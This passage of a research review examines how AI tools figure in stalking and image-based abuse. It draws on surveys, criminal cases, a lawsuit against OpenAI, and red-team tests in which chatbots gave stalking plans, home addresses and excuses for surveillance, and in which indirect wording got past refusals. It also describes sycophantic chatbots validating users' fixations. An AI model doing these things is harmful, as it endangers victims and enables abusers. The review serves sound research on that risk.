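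The larger 2026 survey supports much of this. Creators most often said they wanted to experiment with the technology or show off, and sharers most often said they did it for fun. But 22% of creators and 26% of sharers said they wanted to destroy the target's reputation. Those are high shares for an admission of malice in a questionnaire, and some of those who ticked "joke" presumably had other motives too.

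The interviews and the survey differ on who the targets are. Flynn and colleagues heard more about friends and strangers than earlier researchers on image-based abuse had, and they regard the small number of partner cases as a limitation of their recruitment. Partners were the most common targets in the survey, which suggests they are right. The interviews also averaged 48 minutes, and someone still living with an abuser would find it difficult to talk about the abuse on a call that long.

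Surveys and interviews miss victims who never find out about the images. Most of the fifteen learned of them from the perpetrator, friends or family. The woman whose pictures the online group edited may never have learned of them, since the men assumed that nothing would get back to her. If she didn't, she would answer no in a survey and would not volunteer for an interview. Interviews with victims therefore overrepresent threats and revenge, because a perpetrator who wants to hurt or extort someone has to let them know. Umbach and colleagues suspect that women are less likely than men to discover that someone has abused their images, so surveys may understate how often it happens to women.

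### Effects on victims

*There is nothing fake about the harm*, published in October 2026, draws on the same 25 interviews, so it adds detail but no new participants. The accounts date from June 2024, well before Grok produced sexualised images on request.

Victims described anxiety, depression, shame and, in one case, very heavy drinking. Some withdrew from social life and stopped posting pictures. A woman who worked with children in a small town worried that someone would report her to her employer. Another found an OnlyFans account in her name that showed her face on another woman's naked body. One of her managers, who followed the account, said he had thought it was her side hustle until she told him it was fake.

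For some, a threat alone caused harm. Eight of the fifteen had faced a threat to create an image, and seven had faced a threat to share one. A victim who doesn't know whether an image exists can't ask a website to remove it. One woman described constant anxiety that something might come out.

Three victims tried to report the abuse to the police, who took no action. Officers advised one to change her phone number and told another to delete the photo.

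Flynn and colleagues argue that sexualised deepfakes also cause a harm that real images don't, because victims have to prove that they are fake. Several women dreaded having to persuade a police officer, an employer or a relative that the body in the picture was not theirs. The researchers cite experiments in which people kept believing or relying on deepfakes even after being told they were fake, so the women's fear of not being believed seems reasonable.

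It is less clear that this makes deepfakes worse than real images overall. The researchers compared their interviews with published work on real images, and did not interview a matching group of victims whose images were genuine. Those victims face a different difficulty, because they can't honestly deny that the picture is real. The interviews do establish that being told an image is only a fake is little comfort to a person whose manager believes it is real.

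The clearest link to coercive control comes from a woman whose former partner made fake images of her as she was leaving him. He sent them to her first. She knew they were fake, but he insisted that they showed her and said nobody else would be able to tell. She believed he wanted to humiliate her in front of her family and said "it was about control". Flynn and colleagues call his behaviour gaslighting, or manipulation that makes people doubt their own perception. This is a single account, but it shows how an abuser can use a fake image against a victim before anyone else has seen it.

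### How abusive partners explain what they do

Bellini (2024), in *Abusive Partner Perspectives on Technology Abuse*, pooled seven studies of 152 people known to have abused a partner. They were on programmes that try to change abusers' behaviour, mainly in the UK and the US. The studies took place between 2018 and 2021, before ChatGPT was released, and the abusers did not mention generative tools.

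Most of the abuse that perpetrators admitted to was simple. Bellini counted 56 reports of abusive or threatening messages, 43 of smashing a phone or other device, and 27 of monitoring or surveillance. Only two reports were of sharing intimate images, two of exposing private information, and one of impersonation. Image abuse and impersonation, the kinds of abuse to which generative tools add most, therefore made up three of the 131 reports.

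Bellini warns against treating these numbers as measures of prevalence. Abusers were speaking in front of facilitators and often other abusers, and they admitted to what the group would tolerate. Breaking a phone was acceptable enough to mention, but those who disclosed image abuse or impersonation always showed embarrassment or shame. Some also minimised their abuse. One said he had destroyed one laptop belonging to his partner, then admitted in a later session to destroying several. Others made technically implausible boasts, such as steering the "Wi-Fi waves" around the house to switch a partner's devices on and off.

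Many perpetrators blamed their behaviour on anger or jealousy, and one spoke of a "red mist". Some said they were protecting the family. A man who had banned his children from social media because of online predators extended the ban to his partner. Another, whose wife hung up when he rang to ask why she was late, put the family on a location-sharing app and considered the problem solved. One abuser described a hostile exchange by phone as progress because it was "not as bad as smashing plates again".

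They were also much more willing to describe themselves as victims of technology abuse than as perpetrators. When a facilitator asked one man about his harassing texts, he replied that everyone had sent nasty messages to a partner. Such a man would probably answer no if a survey asked whether he had ever "abused" anyone through technology. Umbach's team avoided this problem by asking about specific acts.

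Several abusers in Bellini's data described their online self as a different person. One said of his old messages to his children, "I don't think I could have written that out as I did." An abuser who has a chatbot write his messages could say this truthfully, but he would still have chosen to send them. Bellini's data are too old to show whether abusers now use that excuse.

Staff on perpetrator programmes could find out whether participants use AI for abuse by asking them. One facilitator told researchers that staff had started opening each session by asking whether anyone had recently used technology to harm someone, and that the men eventually answered. A follow-up question about AI would take seconds. But many facilitators avoid discussing technology at all because they are afraid of giving the rest of the group ideas.

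## Criminal cases, lawsuits and press investigations

Criminal cases provide the most detailed evidence on how stalkers use generative tools. Police with a search warrant can examine an abuser's phone and computer to find out which tools he used and what he was doing before he had them, so they don't have to rely on what he admits. But there are few such cases, and the press prefers to cover extreme ones.

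The weight a detail deserves depends on its source. A defendant who pleads guilty admits the offence and, in some US cases, a written statement of facts. An indictment contains what prosecutors believe they can prove, and a civil complaint gives one side of a dispute. Press reports may repeat any of these or rely on interviews. Accounts of a single case often combine several of these sources. For example, Brett Dadig, an American who stalked 11 women, pleaded guilty, but his plea doesn't establish what ChatGPT wrote to him.

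### Florence's chatbots

James Florence, an IT professional from Plymouth, Massachusetts, stalked more than a dozen women over 16 years. He knew them personally, and many were relatives or close friends, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Massachusetts (*Serial Cyberstalker Who Terrorized Women for 16 Years Sentenced to Nine Years*). Of the seven victims in the charges, one had been his friend for almost 20 years and another was a sexual partner he had secretly filmed.

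This appears to be the US case mentioned earlier, in which a chatbot gave strangers a victim's details. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Agreed Upon Statement of Facts* (2025), Florence admitted making at least three chatbots, on two platforms, that posed as one of the women. He supplied her name, picture, and personal and professional information. A user who asked where she lived could get her real home address, followed by "Why don't you come over?"

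The chatbots came late in the campaign. Most of what Florence admitted to needed only stolen passwords, fake accounts and ordinary editing software.

| When | What Florence did |
|---|---|
| About 2010 to 2011 | Took over two victims' social media accounts |
| 2011 to 2013 | Posted victims' faces on other women's naked or half-naked bodies |
| Late 2017 | Posted an advert for casual sex that seemed to come from the woman he later used for the chatbots |
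| By February 2023 | Published altered nudes of her with her driving licence, phone number and home address |
| September 2023 to July 2024 | Ran the chatbots that posed as her |

Her address was therefore public at least seven months before the first chatbot. Strangers who saw those posts threatened to send the pictures to her colleagues or students unless she made sexual images for them.

A chatbot can hold a separate sexual conversation with each visitor and then invite him over, whereas an advert gives everyone the same text. A man who turns up after such a chat may sincerely believe that the woman asked him to come. The admitted facts in this case include no such visit, but they do include dozens of distressing texts, emails and calls from strangers. Prosecutors did not work out which of these resulted from the chatbots and which from the older posts.

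It is also unclear how many of the fake nudes involved AI, because prosecutors called them "AI-generated or photoshopped" without separating the two. Florence monitored two of the women through automatic alerts from a website that collects personal data, which required no generative tool.

He had customised the appearance of his own Snapchat chatbot, and it closely resembled the woman in one of the pictures he used to harass her. This was found in the search of his devices, and no victim could have reported it.

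Florence pleaded guilty to seven counts of cyberstalking and one count of possessing child sexual abuse images. In July 2025 a judge sentenced him to nine years in prison. The friend of almost 20 years said she had become nervous about going to the grocery store, in case someone there thought they had talked to her online.

### Ward and the wrong suspect

Jakob Ward used AI-generated images while pretending to be the abusive former partner of his victim, Paris Shears. *Woman Thought Abusive Ex Was Behind AI Deepfakes* (Tech Times UK, 2026) tells the story largely through Shears, who is from Southampton and has spoken publicly about it.

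In May 2026 someone on Instagram began sending Shears AI-generated pictures of her in underwear, then an AI-generated nude video and a request to meet. The sender mentioned private sexual experiences from her relationship with her ex, so she assumed he was behind it. She went to the police, who believed the messages came from outside the UK.

On 3 August someone left a parcel at the end of her road containing a love letter, a bag of semen and printed pictures of her, some of them edited with AI. The DNA was Ward's. He was a friend she had known since she was 16, and he had been comforting her as she told him how frightened she was. She had suspected her ex, and the parcel's location seemed to confirm this because a restraining order barred him from entering the road. Ward knew about the order and where its boundary lay.

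Ward admitted stalking, creating a purported intimate image of an adult, theft and two possession offences. On 16 October a judge at Winchester Crown Court sentenced him to 32 months in prison and imposed a ten-year restraining order.

AI generated the pictures and the video, but the impersonation worked because the private details and the position of the parcel made Shears suspect her ex. A fake picture of her in underwear doesn't point to any particular man. A trusted friend may know nearly as much about someone as a partner does.

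The case also shows that victims answering surveys may name the wrong perpetrator. If Shears had answered a survey in June, she would have named a former partner. The share of perpetrators recorded as partners in the ten-country survey therefore depends on victims identifying them correctly, and someone who receives a fake nude from an anonymous account is often guessing. That share could be too high or too low, because an abusive partner can also pose as a stranger.

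A wrong guess can also hurt the person blamed. Shears's ex was already under a restraining order, and a credible report that he had approached her road could have put him in serious trouble. Police resolved the question with physical evidence that Ward had left. If Ward had stayed online, they would have had to trace him through his accounts, which is often much harder.

### Fake images in other prosecutions

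James Strahler, a 38-year-old Ohio man, used both fake images and covertly taken ones. His targets included former partners, according to WHIO's *Man accused of cyberstalking, creating AI-generated obscene material learns punishment* (2026). Cole's *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* (2026) reports that one woman told police she and her mother had received 31 calls and texts in nine days. These included threats of sexual assault and pictures of the woman changing and using the bathroom in her own home. Strahler also sent AI-generated pictures of her having sex with several men, including relatives.

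The covert pictures were probably frightening on their own, since someone had evidently been watching her at home. Strahler used AI to add fabricated scenes that included the rest of the family. He also made images of local boys in sex acts with their mothers and grandmothers.

Local police charged him with misdemeanours in January 2025, and he kept harassing his victims after his release. They charged him again in April. More women came forward in June, and the police handed the case to the FBI. In September 2026 a judge sentenced him to 15 years. He was the first person convicted under the Take It Down Act, which makes it a US federal crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones. Much of his offending involved child sexual abuse material, so his sentence is a poor guide to what someone would get for making fake nudes of a former partner.

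In an Australian case, by contrast, William Yeates avoided jail after turning a teenager's graduation photograph into a pornographic deepfake. The Queenslander's *‘Degrading’: deepfake porn offender spared time in jail* (2026) describes him as obsessed. He was the first person prosecuted under Australia's federal laws on deepfake pornography.

In July 2024, Fenwick, a 17-year-old student in Devon, England, approached a member of staff at his college in person and asked her to go to a prom with him. She refused. Later he asked her on a date, secretly photographed her and sent her a friend request. The college told him to stay away from her. That November she received requests from two new Instagram accounts, one of which stated a wish to kidnap her and a second victim, according to Hello Rayo's *Devon student sentenced after stalking college staff*. Fenwick also made sexualised deepfakes of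 staff and talked to them, according to the headline of FE Week's *Student stalked staff and talked to their deep fakes*. Like Florence's Snapchat chatbot, this seems to have been a private use of AI that was part of the fixation and could not frighten anyone until it was discovered.

In a similar case, still at the charging stage in June 2026, federal prosecutors accuse a New York man of harassing a Georgia college student for months. WDEF's *New York man accused of harassing Georgia student with AI-generated nudes* (2026) reports that the alleged harassment included racist messages.

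### Dadig and the chatbot he called a therapist

Brett Dadig's case is the best-known one in which a chatbot may have encouraged a stalker. He met most of the 11 women in the case at gyms, where several of them worked. He was romantically interested in many of them but wasn't a former partner of any.

*Whitehall Borough Resident Pleads Guilty to 11 Counts of Cyberstalking* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Western District of Pennsylvania, 2026) describes Dadig's conduct from May to November 2025. He turned up uninvited at women's homes and workplaces, followed them, and posted their names, pictures and locations online. On his podcast and social media, he talked about breaking victims' jaws and fingers. Two women in Pittsburgh obtained protection orders, and he violated both. When gyms in one city banned him, he moved on to another city.

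None of that required AI, but prosecutors alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged Dadig. According to Court Watch's *ChatGPT Told a Violent Stalker to Embrace the Haters, Indictment Says*, he described it on his podcast as his "therapist" and "best friend". He said it had urged him to keep podcasting because the "haters" brought him relevance and money. It had also told him that he might meet his future wife at a gym and should keep messaging women.

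The indictment takes the words it attributes to ChatGPT from Dadig's own account. The reporter Paula Reed Ward, in *Indictment says accused cyberstalker blames ChatGPT for condoning behavior*, presents the chatbot's encouragement as his claim. The U.S. Attorney's Office later went further and wrote that he had "relied on advice" from a chatbot. Dadig was talking to an audience before his arrest, so he wasn't inventing a defence, but he was promoting himself and had good reason to pick the most flattering replies.

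The replies are also hard to judge without Dadig's questions. Telling a lonely man that he might meet someone at the gym is ordinary advice, but it becomes dangerous if he has just explained that several gyms have banned him for harassing women. None of the reported replies includes an instruction to follow or threaten anyone, and the reports don't show how much information ChatGPT had about him.

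It is also unclear whether Dadig started harassing women before he started discussing them with ChatGPT. Court Watch dates the first gym bans to the summer of 2024, almost a year before the conduct in the charges. If that is right, he had been harassing women for some time before that conduct, but which came first would still depend on when the ChatGPT discussions began.

He pleaded guilty in March 2026. In October a judge sentenced him to nearly four years in prison, according to WPXI's *Convicted cyberstalker sentenced to years in prison for harassing women online* (2026). The sentencing guideline range was 41 to 51 months.

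### A victim sues OpenAI

On 9 April 2026 a San Francisco woman, identified only as Jane Doe, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over harassment by her former boyfriend, a 53-year-old entrepreneur. Her lawyers argue that GPT-4o, the model he used, had a defective design, according to the Daily Journal's *Lawsuit claims OpenAI model fueled man's violent breakdown* (2026).

*Woman Sues OpenAI, Saying ChatGPT Unleashed a Vicious Stalker Against Her* (Dupré) reports the account of the plaintiff, Doe. Her former partner talked through their 2024 break-up with ChatGPT and used it more and more. By August 2025 he believed he had discovered a cure for sleep apnoea and that powerful people were targeting him. ChatGPT allegedly rated him a "level ten in sanity" and described Doe as a manipulator. He had it write dozens of pseudo-psychological reports about her mental health and sent them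 to her friends, relatives and professional contacts. He also threatened Doe and her family with violence.

Some of these allegations would be easier for a court to check than others. Many people received the reports, and if the man made them with ChatGPT, his account should contain the drafts. The claim that ChatGPT drove him into delusion is much harder to prove, because his illness may have led him to use ChatGPT more. A rejected partner could always write to someone's employer, but without AI few could produce dozens of documents that read like clinical assessments.

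Doe's claims about OpenAI's own conduct are more specific. She wrote to the company in November 2025, and it replied that her report was "extremely serious and troubling" but did not follow up. According to The Decoder's *Stalking victim sues OpenAI claiming ChatGPT fueled her ex-partner’s delusions*, OpenAI's systems had already blocked the man's account for content about "mass casualty weapons", but an employee had restored it. Doe counts at least three warnings. In January 2026 police arrested the man on four felony counts, for bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. A court found him unfit to stand trial, and a procedural error then led to his release.

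Doe asked for an order requiring OpenAI to suspend his accounts and preserve his conversations, which she thinks could reveal where he is and what he plans to do. OpenAI said in April that it had suspended the accounts it had identified and was reviewing the filing. It had not agreed to her other requests.

Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* places the suit among several about violence by ChatGPT users, including one over a murder-suicide. Doe's case is unusual among them because she is alive and says she warned OpenAI during the abuse. Whether a provider is legally liable for what its users do is still disputed.

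### Futurism's ten cases

In February 2026 the news site Futurism reported that it had identified at least ten cases in which ChatGPT or another chatbot fed a user's fixation on a real person. The site said this led to domestic abuse, harassment and stalking.

The law firm C.A. Goldberg, which has been looking into claims against AI companies, drew on the investigation to list harms that include murder threats, surveillance, image-based abuse, and physical abuse by people with no history of domestic violence. The last of these, if true, would suggest that chatbots had made some people abusive who otherwise would not have been. But a clean record is weak evidence of this, because coercive control often goes unreported for years, and a relative who says that someone "changed" may never have known about it.

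One man in the investigation posted ChatGPT-generated material about court proceedings after his stalking had led his ex to obtain a protection order. The posts let him continue the dispute in public after the court had told him to leave her alone. A chatbot can make such posts look more like legal argument than harassment.

Press accounts also describe uses of AI that researchers have not measured. STOMP's *S’pore man targeted by former schoolmate who posted AI images of them* (2026) describes a single man who learned that AI images online showed him with a supposed fiancée and their baby. These images were not sexual, so the survey questions on sexualised deepfakes would have missed them. They could still harm him, for example if his employer or a new partner believed them.

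### How agreement could feed a fixation

Doe's lawyers and many reporters point to sycophancy as the mechanism. It starts in training, because developers tune chatbots partly on people's ratings of answers, and people tend to like answers that agree with them. The DeepLearning.AI article *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes* explains that the models behind ChatGPT are tuned to be helpful and positive. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update because it had made ChatGPT agree with users excessively.

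Suppose a man's former girlfriend has stopped answering his messages, and he asks a chatbot why.

1. He describes the break-up, and the chatbot can't check his version.
2. An agreeable reply accepts that she has treated him unfairly.
3. The chatbot bases each reply on the conversation so far, so her unfairness is now an assumption. If it remembers earlier chats, the assumption can carry over to the next day.
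4. He writes to her again and she blocks him. He tells the chatbot, which can easily interpret the block as more unfairness.
5. His friends get tired of the subject or tell him to leave her alone. The chatbot does neither, so he talks to it more and to them less.

A researcher quoted in Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine* calls the result "a sort of echo chamber for one". The fourth step is probably the most dangerous in a stalking case, because a block or a gym ban ordinarily tells a person that the attention is unwelcome. According to Dadig, ChatGPT described the people who objected to him as evidence that he was succeeding.

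Some evidence supports the middle of this sequence. Psychiatric Times (2025) cites a Stanford study in which chatbots validated delusional beliefs instead of challenging them. The Independent describes a preprint on more than a dozen cases in which chatbots seemed to reinforce delusions, including persecutory and romantic ones. A stalker may have either kind of delusion, believing that the victim is plotting against him or secretly loves him, and some believe one and then the other.

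There is much less evidence for the last step, from believing something about a person to pursuing that person. Many people complain about an ex to a sympathetic friend and never contact the ex. Some users may even write to a chatbot instead of to the ex, and those cases would not reach the courts or the press.

### Illness, selection and missing transcripts

In the two best-documented cases where sycophancy may have played a part, the men were seriously ill. According to TribLive, Dadig's lawyer told the court that Dadig had been diagnosed with bipolar disorder and had been in hospital three times in Florida in the autumn of 2025. Doe's former boyfriend was too unwell to stand trial. Mania could make someone both talk to a chatbot all night and harass people, without either behaviour causing the other. Stalkers had delusions of love and persecution long before chatbots existed, and according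 to Scientific American, the delusions that appear in conversations with chatbots also follow familiar patterns.

A chatbot's agreement could still do harm when the user is already ill. Someone who is becoming manic may especially need to hear doubt, and a chatbot that agrees could make the episode longer or worse. But these cases don't support a conclusion about stalkers in general, most of whom are probably not psychotic. Lisa's former partner, for example, seems to have acted without a delusion or encouragement.

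A bigger difficulty is that reporters choose which cases to cover. Court Watch repeats an estimate that around 560,000 people a week may exchange messages with ChatGPT that indicate mania or psychosis. If one in 1,000 of them (an invented rate) would stalk or harass someone within a year even if chatbots didn't exist, that would be 560 people, many of whose chats would contain something that sounded like encouragement. A journalist looking for ten such cases could find them even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone's behaviour.

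For the same reason, the true number may be higher than ten. Futurism could only find cases in which somebody knew about the chats and was willing to talk. Joseph Pierre, a psychiatrist at the University of California, San Francisco, has said that troubling cases are rare, but many abusers never see a psychiatrist. The preprint doesn't establish how common these cases are either, because it draws on news reports and online forums, which have the same selection problem and may include some of the same stories.

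Complete transcripts would help more than additional anecdotes. Dadig's audience heard only the replies he chose to repeat, and Doe saw the reports her ex sent out but not the conversations that produced them. With full records, an investigator could compare each threat with what the chatbot had written the night before and see whether it had ever told the man to stop. OpenAI holds such records for its own users. According to *Man Flagged by ChatGPT Pleads Guilty in Stalking Case* (Colton, 2026), they have already played a part in at least one prosecution, that of Darren Zhou, a Florida man who has pleaded guilty.

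OpenAI may also have run a useful experiment by accident in August 2025, when it moved all its users from GPT-4o, which it had acknowledged was too sycophantic, to GPT-5. After complaints, it brought GPT-4o back almost at once. If sycophancy feeds fixations, people already preoccupied with an ex should have written about that person differently while GPT-4o was unavailable. That period was short, and only OpenAI could make the comparison.

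### Counting cases that involve AI

Two public databases of AI incidents include the Dadig case. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1506* describes ChatGPT's role as alleged. The OECD's *ChatGPT Cited in Stalking and Harassment Case Involving Multiple Women* (2025) goes further and states that the system played "a pivotal role". It bases this on the wording of news articles, which rely on an indictment that quotes Dadig. Such databases are useful for finding cases, but their counts mostly reflect press attention, and they leave out cases that reporters didn't cover.

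Court records offer another way to count cases, but only those involving fake images. Ward was convicted of creating a purported intimate image and Strahler of publishing digital forgeries, and both offence names identify the material as fake. Counting such convictions would give a usable figure for fake sexual images, but not for the software used to make them. The count would miss Dadig, whose offences were cyberstalking, interstate stalking and interstate threats. It would also miss Florence, whom prosecutors charged with cyberstalking, although his chatbots are the clearest example of AI in any of these cases.

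A police force would need a separate marker on the file to count cases involving chatbots, and an officer with time to read the suspect's chat history. Police are already short of time in simpler cases. In Strahler's case, about five months passed between the first misdemeanour charges and the reports that led local police to hand him over to the FBI, and he was harassing women for much of that period.

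An "AI involved" marker could become as redundant as the "online flag" on British police files. In a few years most suspects will have used a chatbot for something, and officers would tick the box even when that use had nothing to do with the offence. A more useful form would have the officer record what the suspect used the tool for: making an image, imitating a voice, writing messages, searching for an address or getting advice about the victim.

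## Tests of what AI tools will do for a stalker

A test shows what someone can get an AI tool to do, such as write a stalking plan, but not how often abusers use it that way. A refusal shows only that one request failed on one day, and an abuser can reword the request or open a different chatbot.

Tests have an advantage over the criminal cases because the tester can see both sides of the conversation, which Dadig's listeners and Doe could not. Some testers also measured what people could do without AI, which is needed to work out what the tools add.

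### Investigators posing as stalkers

In December 2025, reporters at Futurism posed as would-be stalkers to test Grok. Harrison Dupré reports in *Elon Musk’s Grok Is Providing Extremely Detailed and Creepy Instructions for Stalking* that when they asked about stalking a former partner, Grok gave them a plan in stages, from the break-up to physical violence. The plan included covert tracking, spyware and blackmail with intimate images. ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI declined the same requests and in some cases suggested mental healthcare.

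Harrison Dupré points out that few stalkers would describe themselves as stalkers to a chatbot, so the reporters also posed as a student who wanted to run into a classmate outside lessons. Grok produced a plan for learning her timetable. The classmate was invented, but when the reporters named a university and said she was a student athlete, Grok searched match schedules and social media profiles and made its plan more specific.

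The reporters told Grok that a touring pop star was their girlfriend and was ignoring them. Grok went along with this and predicted an affectionate text after the tour. It later gave them map links to hotels where it said the star was staying. When they asked about meeting a professional athlete at his house, Grok declined to help but described the house and suggested other places to find him.

The replies about the classmate and the pop star are more worrying than the plan for stalking an ex, much of which resembles what victims' organisations publish to help people recognise stalking. Those replies concerned one person's movements, which no leaflet would contain, and the requests included nothing as obvious as the word "stalker". The article doesn't give the total number of requests, so a failure rate can't be calculated from it. It also doesn't mention repeating any requests, and chatbots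 can answer the same question differently on different days.

Refuge has run its own tests of several chatbots, which Emma Pickering described to McGlynn and colleagues in January 2026. Staff asked how to stalk someone secretly and how to post harmful material anonymously. Chatbots gave them the information and, in some cases, gave further ways to avoid being identified without being asked. Pickering said some chatbots had better safeguards than others.

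The published evidence for these trials is Pickering's description in an interview, although CARE's *AI Chatbots can help abusers harass women, warns Refuge* presents them as research findings. She did not name the chatbots or say how many questions her team asked. But the team knows what abusers try to do, so its questions may have been more realistic than a reporter's.

The earliest test, now mainly of historical interest, was done for UNESCO. *Technology-Facilitated Gender-Based Violence in an Era of Generative AI* (Chowdhury, 2023) tested three unnamed models: a chatbot, an image generator and a model that accepted both text and pictures. Chowdhury played an attacker with some technical skill who was targeting one woman. The four scenarios were harassing messages, hacking and stalking, false stories about the target's past, and image-based abuse. Attempts were scored on how well they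 worked, how easy they were and how useful the reply would be to a real attacker.

The chatbot wrote insults about a fictional woman's looks and opinions, and it wrote code for posting comments automatically. When the target was a fictional man, it insulted only his looks. The model that accepted pictures kept failing with an error partway through its insults, but it listed websites where a user could look for someone's address. Two years later, Grok could search for the address itself and return it.

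In both Refuge's trials and UNESCO's, indirect requests sometimes succeeded where direct ones had failed.

### Refusal rates across several models

A better test would put the same few hundred stalking requests to every major chatbot and publish the refusal rates. No research group appears to have published such a test of current models in 2026. AI companies may run similar tests before they release a model, but McGlynn and colleagues found no indication that xAI had tested whether Grok would help with stalking or doxxing. xAI published refusal rates only for other harms, including weapons, self-harm and child sexual abuse material.

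The experiment by Lyu and colleagues on excuses for abuse comes closest to a multi-model evaluation. On 21 December 2025 they sent each of six systems 1,600 prompts, covering 320 scenarios in five wordings each. Each prompt asked for a short message to a woman justifying one of four kinds of abuse: image-based sexual abuse, tracking and monitoring, persistent sexual harassment, or threats. The team varied the man's relationship to the woman, whether she had ever consented, and how firmly she had objected.

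The researchers sorted the replies into refusals, messages with a warning, and messages without one. Software classified about 85% of the replies and people checked the rest.

| System | Refused | Wrote the message with a warning | Wrote it without a warning | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1,546 | 43 | 11 | 96.6% |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 1,458 | 68 | 74 | 91.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14 | 13 | 1,573 | 0.9% |
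| Qwen 3 Next 80B | 6 | 5 | 1,589 | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 3 | 3 | 1,594 | 0.2% |
| Mistral Small 2512 | 0 | 0 | 1,600 | 0.0% |

ChatGPT and Claude, the two stricter systems, were more likely to write the message when the woman was a partner than when she was a stranger. ChatGPT complied with 19.1% of the prompts about a long-term partner and 15.3% of those about a wife or live-in partner, but only 3.4% of those about a stranger. Of the 54 messages Claude wrote, 30 were to a wife or live-in partner and one was to a stranger. About two-thirds of the 54 justified tracking or monitoring.

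To isolate this effect, the team sent 300 pairs of prompts that were identical except for the description of the woman. Calling her a wife, fiancée or partner instead of a stranger or acquaintance made ChatGPT 4.4 times as likely to comply and Claude 10.8 times as likely. The team drew more of these pairs from scenarios in which the systems had already complied, so the ratios don't apply to requests in general. The effect is still worrying for victims of domestic abuse, because the systems complied most readily when the prompt described the kind of relationship in which that abuse happens.

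The failures were also repeatable. When the team sent the successful prompts again a week later, all 54 worked on Claude and 140 of 142 worked on ChatGPT.

But a message excusing surveillance is different from instructions for carrying it out, and a system may refuse one and supply the other. Gemini declined Futurism's stalking requests in the same month that Gemini 3 Flash wrote almost every excuse the researchers asked for. The two tests may have used different versions of Gemini, but a good result on one kind of request does not establish a good result on the other. The researchers' experiment was also limited to English and did not cover doxxing.

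The closest evidence on doxxing comes from Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling for Pennies*. They asked AI models to compile a profile of each of 30 consenting computer scientists from a name and an employer. Without web access, DeepSeek V3 refused 0% of requests, GPT-4o 10%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 70% and Qwen3 Coder 97%. With ordinary web search, none of these models refused any request, but Gemini's research mode, which carries out longer searches, refused every time.

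The models therefore refused most often when they had almost no accurate information to reveal. Some of those refusals may only have been statements that the model had no information about the person. The models are also older, so these rates may not hold for current ones.

### Finding people

In Futurism's other test of Grok, published earlier the same week, reporters asked only for addresses. *Elon Musk’s Grok AI Is Doxxing Home Addresses of Everyday People*, by Harrison Dupré, describes how they gave the free version the names of 33 people who were not public figures. Grok returned a correct current home address for ten of them, a former home address for seven and a work address for four. In a dozen cases it returned details of other people, often with similar names. It declined outright only once. Without being asked, it also gave phone numbers, email addresses, and relatives' names and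 addresses. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude declined comparable requests.

The share of current addresses (30%) is only a rough guide, because the reporters chose the names themselves and tested only 33. Sherman (2026), in *Dear Chatbots*, connects the results to data brokers, which collect and sell personal records. Anyone with enough patience can already search the brokers' websites, so Grok mostly saved the user time. The addresses were American, and a chatbot would probably find fewer in countries where brokers hold less information.

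Building a full profile costs a little more. The best version of Chen and colleagues' system found about 96 facts about each of the 30 scientists, and 93% of those facts were correct. It took about 21 minutes per person and cost less than $3. Human experts took 18 minutes per person and found about 15 facts, all correct. A faster version of the system found 70 facts in about five minutes with similar accuracy.

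Some of the facts were inferences that no single page stated. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a blog post whose writer never mentions age, sex or city, but reveals all three through remarks about a road junction, a purchase and an old television series. The researchers chose computer scientists partly because much reliable information about them is public, so most people would be harder to profile. Ninety-six facts may also be less useful to a stalker than they sound, since accomplishments were among the most common kinds.

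Posting anonymously now offers less protection than it did. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested an AI agent on 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. They removed the names and links, then had the agent try to identify each person. It correctly identified 226 (67%) and named the wrong person in 25 cases, at a cost of $1 to $4 per user. On two smaller sets of Reddit users, it identified between 25% and 52%.

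These users had openly linked their accounts to their names, and Lermen and colleagues say they were much easier to identify than most anonymous users. Identification rates were lower for people in partly redacted interviews released by the AI company Anthropic. The same team named 9 of 33 scientists who had talked about their past research in these interviews. *AgentDoxx* (2026) covered all 1,250 interviews in the collection, including those with people in ordinary and creative jobs, and found 43 matches (3.4%). Both interview figures are estimates because the interviewees' true identities are unknown. Much of the gap between 67% and 3.4% probably comes from how much each group had published under their own names.

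A stalker may also look for a known person's anonymous account. Lermen and colleagues tested this by matching Hacker News accounts with LinkedIn profiles, using a threshold at which 99% of the matches were correct. They found 45% of the true pairs, compared with 0.1% for an older method. When they tried to match Reddit users' activity across different film forums, they found only 2.8% at the same accuracy. A person who opens a new account and posts about new subjects may therefore still be fairly hard to find.

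AI models can work out where a photograph was taken even without a landmark or a location tag. *Doxing via the Lens* (Luo, Lu and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 models with 268 people who had no special training, using 500 pictures taken for the study in six Californian cities. On its first guess, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, placed 19.7% of the photographs within 564 metres, the distance California's privacy law uses to define a precise location. The people placed 6.0% that closely. Claude models gave a usable address for fewer than a quarter of the photographs when asked for one guess.

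A circle with a radius of 564 metres covers about one square kilometre, which in a city can include thousands of homes. Photographs taken in or around a home were also harder to place than those of someone out in public. The median error may matter more to a victim in hiding. When Gemini 2.5 Pro gave an answer, half of its guesses were within 4.6 kilometres, which is often close enough to identify the right town or district. The median error for the people was 37 kilometres.

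The comparison probably makes the models look a little better than they are. The people were paid online workers, whereas a determined former partner might spend all weekend on one picture. The researchers also deliberately included details such as house numbers and car number plates in some scenes. But *Not Where You Think* (2026) reached a similar conclusion after excluding famous landmarks and obvious clues, and it lists stalking as one of the dangers.

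### An abuser who already knows the victim

These experiments mostly simulate an attacker who is a stranger to the victim. Chen and colleagues state this assumption explicitly, and the attacker in the photograph study knows nothing about the person in the picture. Most of what the experiments measure would be of little use to an abuser who lives with the victim.

A staged plan may not add much either. The abusers in Bellini's studies sent threatening messages, broke phones and did simple monitoring, none of which requires such a plan. Advice on avoiding identification, which Refuge obtained in its trials, could be more useful to them. A former partner is often the first person a victim suspects, and someone with little technical skill may not know how to hide their identity.

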